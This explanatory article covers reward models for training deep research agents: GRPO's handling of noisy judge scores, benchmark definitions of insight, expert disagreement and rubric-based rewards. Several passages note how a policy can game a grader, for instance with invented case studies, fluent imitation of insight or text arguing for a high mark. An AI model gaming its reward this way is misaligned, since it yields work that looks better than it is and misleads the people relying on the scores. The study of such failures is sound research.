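# Reward models for open-ended research tasks that have no checkable answer

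## Why checking answers works for mathematics and code but not for research reports

A reward model is any model that scores the quality of a text or picks the better of two texts. Some are trained specifically for this, and others are ordinary language models prompted to give a score. Developers use them in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones.

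For some tasks, a program can determine the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or by running code against its tests. A literature review, a research plan or an analysis of evidence has no answer key. Developers still want to train models on this work, especially deep research agents, which search, read sources and write long reports with citations. The reward for this work has to come from another source, and most of the difficulties with reward models for research arise from that need.

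### How the training works

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of outputs from the policy, commonly eight or sixteen. The outputs differ because the policy chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. Each output gets a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so. The policy learns from the differences among its own outputs, so nobody has to write an example answer for it to imitate.

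The usual rule for turning rewards into adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each output it computes an advantage, the distance of that output's reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an output more probable, and a negative advantage makes it less probable. Every token in the output receives the same advantage. This matters little for a short calculation, but if a report of several thousand words has one weak section and nine strong ones, all ten are rewarded or penalized equally.

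When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of $G$ answers, $k$ of them correct, is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this standard deviation also sets the size of the update, because it multiplies a direction that leads away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones. An evenly split group moves the policy most, while a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has a standard deviation of zero and does not move it. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, they put the share of groups that produce no update at 44% for groups of eight.

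The standard form of GRPO also includes a restraint, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The trainer subtracts it, times a coefficient $\beta$, from the average reward, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

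where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. A policy that has to stay near its starting point has less room to wander into strange text that happens to score well. It also has less room to improve, so the case for a large $\beta$ depends on how much one distrusts the reward.

### What makes a check a good reward

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the output against a known answer or with a test suite or proof checker. In mathematics it is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, but verifiable rewards can take more than two values. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, notes that scientific and engineering goals are often matters of degree, such as making a program run faster or reducing the error of a numerical method.

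Such checks work because some problems, such as Sudoku, take far longer to solve than to check. The AI researcher Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Often checking is easy because someone has prepared for it. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but a good set of test cases, once written, replaces the reading with a quick run. Wei lists five properties of a task that suits this training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions to one problem. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy describes much the same thing as the ability to practise, which requires fresh starts, many attempts that use few resources, and an automatic reward for each. Both writers assume that the checker gives the same answer the same mark every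 time it runs.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. No measurement supports the word "proportional", but the law fits the record well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor scores to near the ceiling on AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics competitions, within one year. Improvement can also take little data and compute. In a controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition problems with a rule that compared final answers. The run took about three hours on one eight-GPU machine. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on the MATH500 test, and from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, although the training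 problems contained almost no programming. Tidier formatting explains little of the mathematics gain, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%.

Checkers can be wrong. *K2-Horizon* examined tasks that an agent had failed on all four attempts. The leading cause of false failures was that the checker and the reference solution derived the answer in the same way and shared a mistake, so the checker accepted the reference and rejected every correct answer. The paper's remedy is to substitute the expected answer back into the original problem, which is possible because the problem determines the answer independently of the checker.

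### What the check leaves out, even in mathematics

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, because two mistakes may cancel or the policy's guess may happen to be right. A reward based only on the final answer scores lucky and sound reasoning equally. Shao and colleagues found that, as a result, models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and often judged faulty proofs valid. Many mathematical tasks, such as proving a theorem, also have no final answer to compare, because the derivation itself is the answer.

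They replaced the answer key with a trained grader, a language model that scores outputs during training. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the grader learned to predict those scores. Its scores then served as the reward for training a second model to write proofs. Using a lot of computation at test time, the second model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians marked the final proofs.

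The grader could earn full marks by predicting the right score while reporting faults that the proof did not contain. As with answer keys, checking the grader's score does not check its reasons. Shao and colleagues added another model to confirm that the reported faults existed, and the average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

When a grader's opinion replaces a check, the reward no longer closely matches the quality people want. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) represents the true goal of an open-ended task as a hidden quality function $Q(x,y)$ for which no verifier exists. Because nothing computes $Q$, training instead maximizes a proxy reward that stands in for it. A correct final answer is also a proxy, but a very close one. With a looser proxy, the reward can keep rising after real quality has stalled, a stage known as over-optimization.

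Proofs are well suited to grading because mathematicians broadly share a standard of rigour and a proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it. By contrast, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on verifiable rewards, and gives that as the reason for dictating the first seven chapters instead of letting a model draft them.

### The same arithmetic with a judge's scores

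GRPO treats a checker's marks and a language model's scores in the same way. For example, a checker might mark a policy's four solutions to a mathematics problem 1, 0, 0 and 1, and a language model might score the policy's four literature reviews on one question 7, 7, 8 and 7 out of ten.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions: reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
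| Solutions: advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Reviews: reward | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.25 | 0.43 |
| Reviews: advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | | |

The third review gets a larger advantage than either correct solution, even though it scored only one point above the other reviews. The advantages would have been exactly the same if the scores had been 2, 2, 9 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If the judge reads the reviews again and gives the extra point to the second one instead, training moves the policy toward the second review and away from the third.

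A lone correct solution among four also gets +1.73, which is appropriate because that solution is correct and the others are wrong. The calculation treats every difference in score as a real difference in quality. This is reasonable when a checker has verified the answers, but not when a judge could have given the same report either a 7 or an 8.

A language model used as a judge often gives the same response different scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Among pairs of responses in which one was supposed to be better, two of the stronger judges gave even the worse response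 an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. This bunching led to ties. On the ten-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better response strictly higher in 61.2% of pairs and higher or equal in 88.3%, so about a quarter of the pairs tied. Removing the randomness from a judge's output makes the score repeatable but no more correct. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that it lowered agreement with human ratings.

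*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows when GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does harm. It treats each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, so the variance within a group is roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise. GRPO rescales this total to one. The noise hardly matters when the outputs differ widely in quality, but when they are nearly equal, as several reviews from one policy often are, most of what GRPO amplifies is noise. In the paper's experiments with a trained reward model, leaving out the division raised the win rate on a creative-writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards.

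*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) bounds the effect. For groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, the division changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 between mixed groups. For averaged scores, the factor can be as large as the number of people whose answers are averaged, so an item that one person in 40 named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One training run on such scores diverged after about 850 steps. The paper presents this as a worst case, and another model, with a control on output length, trained without trouble.

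Leaving out the division stops the noise from being magnified but does not remove it. Random noise tends to cancel over many prompts, but preference-based reward models also have steady biases, which do not cancel. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, name response length and formatting quirks among the surface features that such models come to rely on.

### What a research task lacks

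A better judge would help with all of this, but research tasks lack most of what a judge would need to be better.

A research report has no single right answer. Two good reviews of the same literature can divide it by method or by period and stress different disagreements. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, the handling of contradictions, calibrated uncertainty and coherence as separate ways for a report to succeed or fail, and adds that quality depends on the question asked. A research plan is even harder to check, because the natural test is to carry it out, and nobody can do that for every plan a policy samples. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which can be stated in a sentence but takes years to test for benefits to people.

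There is also no complete list of what a research report should include, whereas test cases specify in advance what a program must do. A review of a blood-pressure drug could describe twenty trials accurately but omit the largest one, which found no benefit. A fact-check of each sentence would find no errors. Only a reader who already knew the literature would notice the omission, and the purpose of the review was to find out what that literature contains.

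The sources are not fixed either. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a deep research agent that repeatedly searches for and fetches pages to build a pool of evidence, $\mathcal{D}$, then uses it to write a report $r$ on the question $q$. Each attempt builds its own pool, so eight reports in one training group may rest on eight different sets of documents. The paper lists three joint requirements for a report: grounding $G(r,\mathcal{D})$, consistency across sources $C(r,\mathcal{D})$, and completeness $U(r,q)$. The first two are judged only against the evidence the agent collected, so an agent that read five weak pages and reported them faithfully could do well on both. Measuring completeness would expose the problem, but that requires the missing list of what the report should cover.

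Judging research reports also takes time and competence. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the experts hired to rank reports needed 45–50 minutes to compare three of them, and 90 minutes when they also marked relevance, recall and citations. That is at least 15 minutes per report. Yin and colleagues scored 61,440 responses in a three-hour mathematics run. At the experts' pace, one person would need more than 15,000 hours to score that many reports, or over seven years of full-time work.

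Paying experts to spend hours checking a report would not guarantee a correct verdict. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists, had them propose questions in areas where they had published as first authors, and asked them to check claims in machine-written reports on those questions. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. On claims with established labels, they were right 60.8% of the time. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on an average sentence, but a report's reliability depends on those claims. Wei's asymmetry is reversed here, since fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

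### Two ways of getting a check back

A program can measure how closely a new review resembles a good one that an expert has already written. The standard tool is ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used it as the reward for revising paragraphs of scientific papers and for answering medical questions. Training made the model worse at both tasks. Its outputs beat those of the untrained model in only 40.8% of comparisons on the paragraphs and 46.7% on the medical answers, where 50% would mean no change. The same reward did help on contract review, where most of the score depends on choosing the right label.

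Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two texts agree in substance. "The evidence supports the treatment" and "the evidence does not support the treatment" share almost all their words, while two sound reviews by different authors may have few phrases in common. A subtler method measures how probable the expert's text becomes after the policy's own reasoning, but it has a related problem. In most of the texts that Xu and colleagues inspected, only 2–3% of the tokens depended noticeably on the preceding reasoning. The rest were function words, synonyms and predictable phrases, which obscured the reasoning's effect on the score. In one case the plain average ranked an abandoned revision above a mostly complete one, because the better attempt made the single token "2" less probable. Giving more weight to the few sensitive tokens turned the loss into a gain, with win rates of 57.8% and 54.2%.

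Expert texts are therefore useful if the grader can recognize the same content in different words. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical conversations, using a judge's 1–10 score as the reward. The model scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test that physicians designed, when the judge was given only the response during training, and 31.7% when the judge could compare the response with a reference answer. But this method reintroduces a judge, and it requires a good answer to every training question in advance.

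The other way is to keep the checker and change the task. A developer can ask questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, and reward the agent for correct answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) names Search-R1 and WebExplorer as agents that use GRPO in this way. This trains part of the skill, since an agent must search persistently and read carefully to find an obscure fact. It does not reward the later work of reconciling sources that disagree, deciding what deserves space, and building a coherent argument. *DR Tulu* (2025) states that training on short questions "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks".

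The experiment by Yin and colleagues gives an idea of how much training on mathematics helps with other tasks, though it tested open-ended conversation rather than reports. Their mathematics-trained model's win rate rose from 26.5% to 64.2% on Arena-Hard and from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, both tests of conversation. Training the same starting model with a reward model on the same number of chat prompts raised the rates to 79.4% and 61.2%. A language model judged both tests, so some of the chat-trained model's lead may reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Length and formatting do not explain the lead, since the chat-trained model still scored higher, 77.0% to 62.8%, on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts both. Training on more checkable questions did little to close the gap, as General-Reasoner-4B scored only 65.0% and 30.3% after training on 46 times as many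 prompts, which had reference answers and covered many subjects.

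## Turning "insightful" and "critical" into qualities that can be scored

To reward research reports for being insightful and critical, developers must first define those qualities in terms a grader can apply. An insightful report draws connections or conclusions that no single source supplies. Critical analysis means judging how well the evidence supports a claim, which studies deserve more weight, why they disagree and what they leave unsettled. The most detailed attempts to score these qualities come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method for comparing agents. Their scoring methods can also supply training rewards.

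### What a grader can check, and what it must judge

The easiest thing to check is whether a citation exists and supports its claim. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. A language model lists the cited statements in each report, a program fetches the cited pages, and the model decides whether each page supports its statement. On a sample of 100 statements, the model agreed with 96% of people's "supported" judgments and 92% of their "unsupported" ones. The check does not assess whether the page itself is reliable.

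A grader can also check whether a report contains a required point. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) took questions from a search engine's logs, along with the pages that users opened after asking them. A language model extracted key points from those pages, and a grader decided whether a report supported, omitted or contradicted each one. Both checks rely on a language model, but the questions it answers are narrow, and a person who had the page could settle most disputes.

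Other qualities can't be tested this way, so a grader has to judge whether a report synthesizes its sources, weighs conflicting evidence fairly, adds anything original and focuses on what is relevant. These judgements depend on the whole report, and originality also depends on what others have already written.

An agent can do well on the judged qualities and badly on the checked ones. In Ning and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's agent had the highest score for insight, 89 out of 100, but only 56 for how well its citations supported its claims. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, scored 82 for insight and 89 for citations. Part of the gap in citation scores arose because the checking program could not fetch some of the pages that commercial agents cited. Even so, which of the two agents earned the higher reward would depend on whether the reward was based only on insight or only on citations.

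### The DeepResearchGym prompt for insightfulness

Ning and colleagues give the grader a question and an answer and prompt it for a whole-number score from 0 to 10. An excellent report has to "go beyond summarizing common knowledge" through original synthesis, less obvious connections or a new way of framing the topic. Any recommendations have to be concrete and workable, and the strongest include real examples of who tried the approach, what they did and what resulted. The prompt describes practical applicability as "paramount".

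That emphasis suits some questions better than others. One question in the benchmark is whether knowledge can be independent of culture. A good answer may contain no recommendations, but a grader that followed the prompt closely would favour a report that added some advice. The prompt also covers little of what critical analysis involves. It lists poor reasoning and lack of support among the faults to look for, but omits conflicting evidence, the quality of studies and uncertainty.

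The grader isn't given sources either, so it has to judge from memory what counts as common knowledge and cannot confirm that a real-world example happened. An invented case study with a named city and a plausible result would satisfy the requirement for specifics as well as a true one.

The prompt caps the score for vague, idealistic or unworkable suggestions at 8. Because it reserves scores of 8 and higher for outstanding answers, a report full of vague advice can still be rated outstanding, and the cap changes the result only when the grader would otherwise have given a 9 or a 10. A later instruction rules out high scores for answers that are correct but generic or shallow, and it probably matters more for most answers. The grader is also instructed not to be generous, yet the Perplexity agent's average was equivalent to 8.9 out of 10.

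Ning and colleagues tell the grader to give the minimum score to any answer meant to game the evaluation, such as an empty answer, one heavy with nonsense or one that includes arguments for a high mark. This discourages the crudest tricks if the grader detects them. It does little against fluent text that imitates insight, such as the invented case study, because such text doesn't look like an attempt to cheat.

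### What changed when an agent trained on these scores

*An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) reused the prompt with small changes. It told the grader to be "harsh" as well as strict and dropped the written justification. Its agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, answered 1,000 questions 20 times each. OpenAI's o3-mini scored every answer for clarity and insightfulness.

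Yamada and colleagues also had o3-mini score answers to half of the questions for factuality, which they define as the share of key points from pages users opened that the answer supports. This measures coverage more than truth, since an error about anything outside those key points doesn't change the score.

Yamada and colleagues added up the scores for each answer, paired the best answer to each question with the worst, and kept the pairs with a large enough gap. They then trained the agent with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Because the scores served only to choose the pairs, this puts less optimization pressure on the grader than GRPO, where the policy keeps producing new outputs for the grader to score. The main run used 983 pairs and took 56 training steps. They then tested the agent on 100 new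 questions.

| | Better answers in the pairs | Worse answers in the pairs | Agent before training | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (0–10) | 8.13 | 4.93 | 6.71 | 8.18 |
| Insightfulness (0–10) | 7.06 | 4.78 | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Factuality (0–100) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 44.3 |

Clarity improved most, then insightfulness, and factuality barely improved. The differences between the answers in each training pair followed the same order. The three scores had equal weight in the sum, but clarity scores varied most and so had the most influence on which answers were chosen for the pairs. Yamada and colleagues add that factuality may have gained little because its data were noisy and covered only some of the questions. Anyone who wants insight more than clarity therefore needs to consider how widely each score varies as well as its weight.

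The same grader, with the same prompts, chose the training pairs and measured the gains, so the results show that the agent learned to produce what o3-mini rewards, but not that a person would find the new answers more insightful. A shorter run of 20 steps on 341 pairs raised the insightfulness score almost as much, to 7.33, and such a quick change may come more from presentation than from better analysis. The number of answers with wrongly formatted citations rose from 6 to 9 out of 100. The agent won an award at a competition at the NeurIPS conference, but the award was for the whole system, including its search tools, so it does not isolate the effect of the training.

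### Replacing one score with many criteria

A single score leaves the grader to decide what counts as insight in each report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each of 101 research questions. People wrote all 2,593 criteria without drafts from a language model. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made a final check. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning they have a scientific or technical background and are good at designing tasks, not that they specialize in each topic.

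The criteria fall into six categories. Explicit requirements cover what the question requests, while implicit requirements cover what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a treatment. Synthesis criteria test whether a report connects its sources and identifies overall trends instead of listing facts. The other three categories cover references, communication and following instructions. Some criteria carry negative weights, so a report loses points for a false statement or a digression.

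In 2025, Gemini's deep research agent earned 67.7% of the available points, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45–50% of the criteria that the agents failed, partly because there are so many implicit requirements. Most of the failed implicit criteria were optional, whereas most of the failed synthesis criteria were ones that Sharma and colleagues considered mandatory. Scores were lower on questions that required longer chains of reasoning.

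The top score has risen since then, although Gemini's agent scored lower in the later test. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) gives scores of 79.8% for the team's own agent, 74.2% for ChatGPT's, 72.9% for Claude's and 64.9% for Gemini's. All four scored lowest on communication and citation quality, two categories with relatively few criteria.

Sharma and colleagues compared three model graders with nine human annotators on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each possible verdict equally. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when the only verdicts were "met" and "not met", and fell to 0.53–0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added. Relative to the number of criteria, people and graders disagreed most over synthesis and references, so synthesis remained hard to judge even when broken into specific criteria.

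The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Short examples inside a criterion raised it by one to three points, but agreement fell by about 20 points when a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples of its own.

### Competing definitions of depth

Du and colleagues define insight or depth as the quality of an article that "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights". This definition is nearly circular, so the meaning comes mostly from the criteria and weights that the grader writes for each task. The grader then scores the report alongside a reference report from an early-2025 version of Gemini's agent, and a final score of 50 means the two are equally good. Du and colleagues added the reference to keep scores from bunching near the top of the scale.

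*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, uses the term "analysis" for finding trends, forming causal or comparative explanations, and drawing conclusions that answer the question. It has 132 tasks built from articles by experts, and each criterion contains the expert's finding. For example, one criterion requires a report to attribute the loss of workers in small cities to a mismatch in the jobs available, and a report that explains the loss without identifying this mismatch doesn't meet it.

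A grader can apply a criterion based on an expert's article without knowing the subject, so much of the judging becomes checking. But a sound conclusion that isn't in the article earns nothing. The analysis score therefore measures agreement with the expert and doesn't reward originality.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes depth even easier to check. It builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and measures how far a report follows each chain. The best of 16 agents scored 57% on a measure that combines this depth with breadth. A report could do well on such a test by covering a lot of established knowledge without evaluating any of it.

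LongCat's report includes results for the same four agents on three of these definitions.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight (DeepResearch Bench, 50 = equal to reference) | 55.8 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Analysis (DeepResearch Bench II, % of criteria met) | 52.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| Synthesis (ResearchRubrics, % of points) | 69.1 | 70.3 | 60.4 | 78.9 |

LongCat leads on all three, but the order of the others changes. Claude's agent comes last on analysis and second on synthesis. The benchmarks use different tasks and some of the gaps are tiny, so the table doesn't show which agent is more insightful. It does suggest that a developer who uses one definition as a reward may be training for something the other two would not reward equally.

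All of these definitions give less attention to critical analysis than to insight. Li and colleagues mention the credibility of sources, but they place it under information recall. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a report contains the kinds of analysis that recur in expert reports. The method's combined score leaves out whether arguments are valid, because the general rules for testing validity still need work.

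### How far experts agree

People have to judge whether these scores are right, and experts often disagree about research writing. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. Three of them scored each report that four agents wrote for 50 tasks in Chinese. Pairs of experts preferred the same report 68.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On 13 of the 50 tasks, a standard measure of consistency was negative, meaning the experts' scores for the same report differed at least as much as the scores of different reports.

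Ning and colleagues found much closer agreement between annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which implies the same choice in well over 90% of comparisons. But all seven annotators had co-written the paper, and the agents' insight scores ranged from 12 to 89, so many of the comparisons may have been easy. The annotators also judged which report was better overall, not which was more insightful. Agreement between their choices and the insightfulness score was 0.84, slightly below the 0.89 for clarity. That supports the score as a measure of general preference but is weak evidence that it isolates insight.

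Disagreement among experts limits any reward model that learns from their choices. Suppose that one report in every pair is truly better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.684 gives $p \approx 0.80$. A fifth of the training labels would be wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match a given expert only 80% of the time. Using the majority opinion of three experts would raise the share of correct labels to about 90%.

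A less encouraging explanation for the same 68.4% could be that 37% of pairs have a clear winner and the rest are matters of taste, on which experts split evenly. A perfect reward model would then match a given expert only 68% of the time. Collecting more opinions on the matters of taste would not help, because those pairs have no right answer, and a reward model could learn only the habits of the people who labeled them. Du and colleagues' data do not show which explanation is closer to the truth.

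The grader matched the experts' preferences in 71.3% of pairs, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. A grader can do this without being a better judge than the experts, by capturing only what they have in common.

Average scores make graders look more reliable for training than they are. With a plain scoring prompt, a grader's average scores for the four agents had a 0.99 correlation with the experts' averages, but the grader matched the experts on only 58.9% of individual pairs of reports. Averages are enough to rank agents on a benchmark, but GRPO compares individual reports from a single policy. Experts would probably find those even harder to rank than reports from four separate agents.

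### From two paragraphs to four criteria

Specific criteria can narrow the room for disagreement. Suppose that two reviews discuss the same three trials of a blood-pressure drug, all invented for this example. The weaker review contains this paragraph:

Three trials have tested whether the drug prevents strokes. The first, with 400 patients, found 30% fewer strokes, and the second, with 600, found 25% fewer. The third, with 12,000, found no difference. More research is needed.

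The stronger review uses the same results differently:

> The drug may prevent strokes in people with severe high blood pressure, but no good evidence shows that it helps anyone else. The two trials that found a benefit enrolled only severe cases. They also deserve less weight, because the doctors knew who was taking the drug. The largest trial blinded its doctors, enrolled mostly mild cases and found no difference. Only a blinded trial in severe cases would show whether severity or blinding explains the conflict.

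Both paragraphs report all three results correctly, so a check of citations or key points would give them nearly the same score. The second paragraph differs in how it uses the results, and four criteria can capture the differences.

| Quality | Vague criterion | Specific criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Compares the trials | States that the two favourable trials enrolled only severe cases, while the largest enrolled mostly mild ones |
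| Weighing of evidence | Evaluates the evidence critically | Gives less weight to the two smaller trials because their doctors knew who was taking the drug |
| Justified conclusion | Draws a balanced conclusion | Concludes that the trials do not show a benefit in mild cases |
| Open questions | Identifies gaps in the research | Proposes a blinded trial in severe cases |

A lenient grader could pass the weak paragraph on most of the vague criteria, because it compares the trials, "mixed" sounds balanced, and "more research is needed" points to a gap. The paragraph fails all four specific criteria, and two graders would be unlikely to disagree about that.

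But someone has to read the trials before writing such criteria, and the criteria then favour that person's explanation. A third review might attribute the conflict to a higher dose in the smaller trials, and it would fail the first criterion even if that explanation were correct. It would pass a looser version, "names a difference between the trials that could explain the conflict", but the grader would then have to check whether the doses really differed.

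## Scoring a report against a list of criteria

Verdicts on specific criteria can be used for training once they are combined into a single number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that rewards a report for what it does well and for the faults it avoids.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each question has its own rubric. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something a good report does and negative for a fault. The grader reads the question, the report and the criteria, and gives each criterion a mark $g_k$. The mark is 1 if the criterion is true of the report and 0 if it is not, so a fault that is present gets a 1. A program then computes the reward:

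$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the sum of the weights of the merits that are present and the faults that are absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the review of the blood-pressure drug lists three positive criteria and one fault. One report meets the first and third criteria but has the fault. A second report is the same except that it does not have the fault.

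| Criterion | Weight | Earned with the fault | Earned without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the two favourable trials enrolled only severe cases | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives less weight to the trials whose doctors knew who was taking the drug | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes a blinded trial in severe cases | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claims that the drug prevents strokes in mild cases | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward | | 7/14 = 0.50 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

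A blank report would score 4/14, or 0.29, because it makes no false claim. This does no harm in standard GRPO. All reports on a question are scored with the same rubric, so the formula amounts to adding points for merits, subtracting points for faults, and then shifting and rescaling the total. The shifting and rescaling don't change GRPO's advantages. If, to avoid amplifying noise, the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, then dividing by the total weight does matter because it keeps questions with long rubrics from dominating the update.

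### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, 20,000 science questions. The questions came from public datasets with reference answers, and language models wrote the rubrics from those answers. The policy wrote 16 responses to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy. Each question and its response had to fit within a combined 3,584 tokens, so the responses were much shorter than research reports.

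The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion is one of four kinds. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks that a response must include to be valid. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. One medical question, for example, is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An essential criterion requires the recommended dose, an important one requires the reason for correcting only part of the problem at first, and an optional one gives credit for interpreting a test result. The pitfall is failing to mention the danger of overcorrection.

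Gunjal and colleagues turned these criteria into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the grader receives the whole list and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The grader can then treat a single error as decisive even if it would not be in the weighted sum, but nobody can trace the rating to particular criteria.

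The trained models were tested on a 1,000-case subset of HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o generated the rubrics used for the last two rows of the table.

| Reward during training | HealthBench subset | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0818 | 0.303 |
| Plain 1–10 rating | 0.2489 | 0.341 |
| 1–10 rating by comparison with a reference answer | 0.3155 | 0.378 |
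| Four general criteria for every question, explicit | 0.2472 | 0.349 |
| Question-specific criteria, explicit | 0.2979 | 0.303 |
| Question-specific criteria, implicit | 0.3194 | 0.366 |

The best rubric variant beat the plain rating by 28% on HealthBench. The science results are less clear because repeated tests of the same model varied by up to five percentage points.

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation on both tests, including when the rubrics came from another model, o3-mini. Scale AI, which did the research, concludes that a capable grader balances criteria better than a simple formula does. The medical result is more striking because HealthBench itself adds up weighted criteria, much as the explicit reward does. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a similar finding on tasks that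 require completeness. In that work, graders that saw a detailed rubric as a whole did better than graders that judged small criteria one by one, because splitting up the task made large omissions harder to notice.

It is less certain that the list format produced the gain over the plain rating, because the rubrics contained information from the reference answers that the plain rating lacked. A grader that saw the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric, and the four general criteria did no better than the plain rating. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from knowing what a good answer to each question contains.

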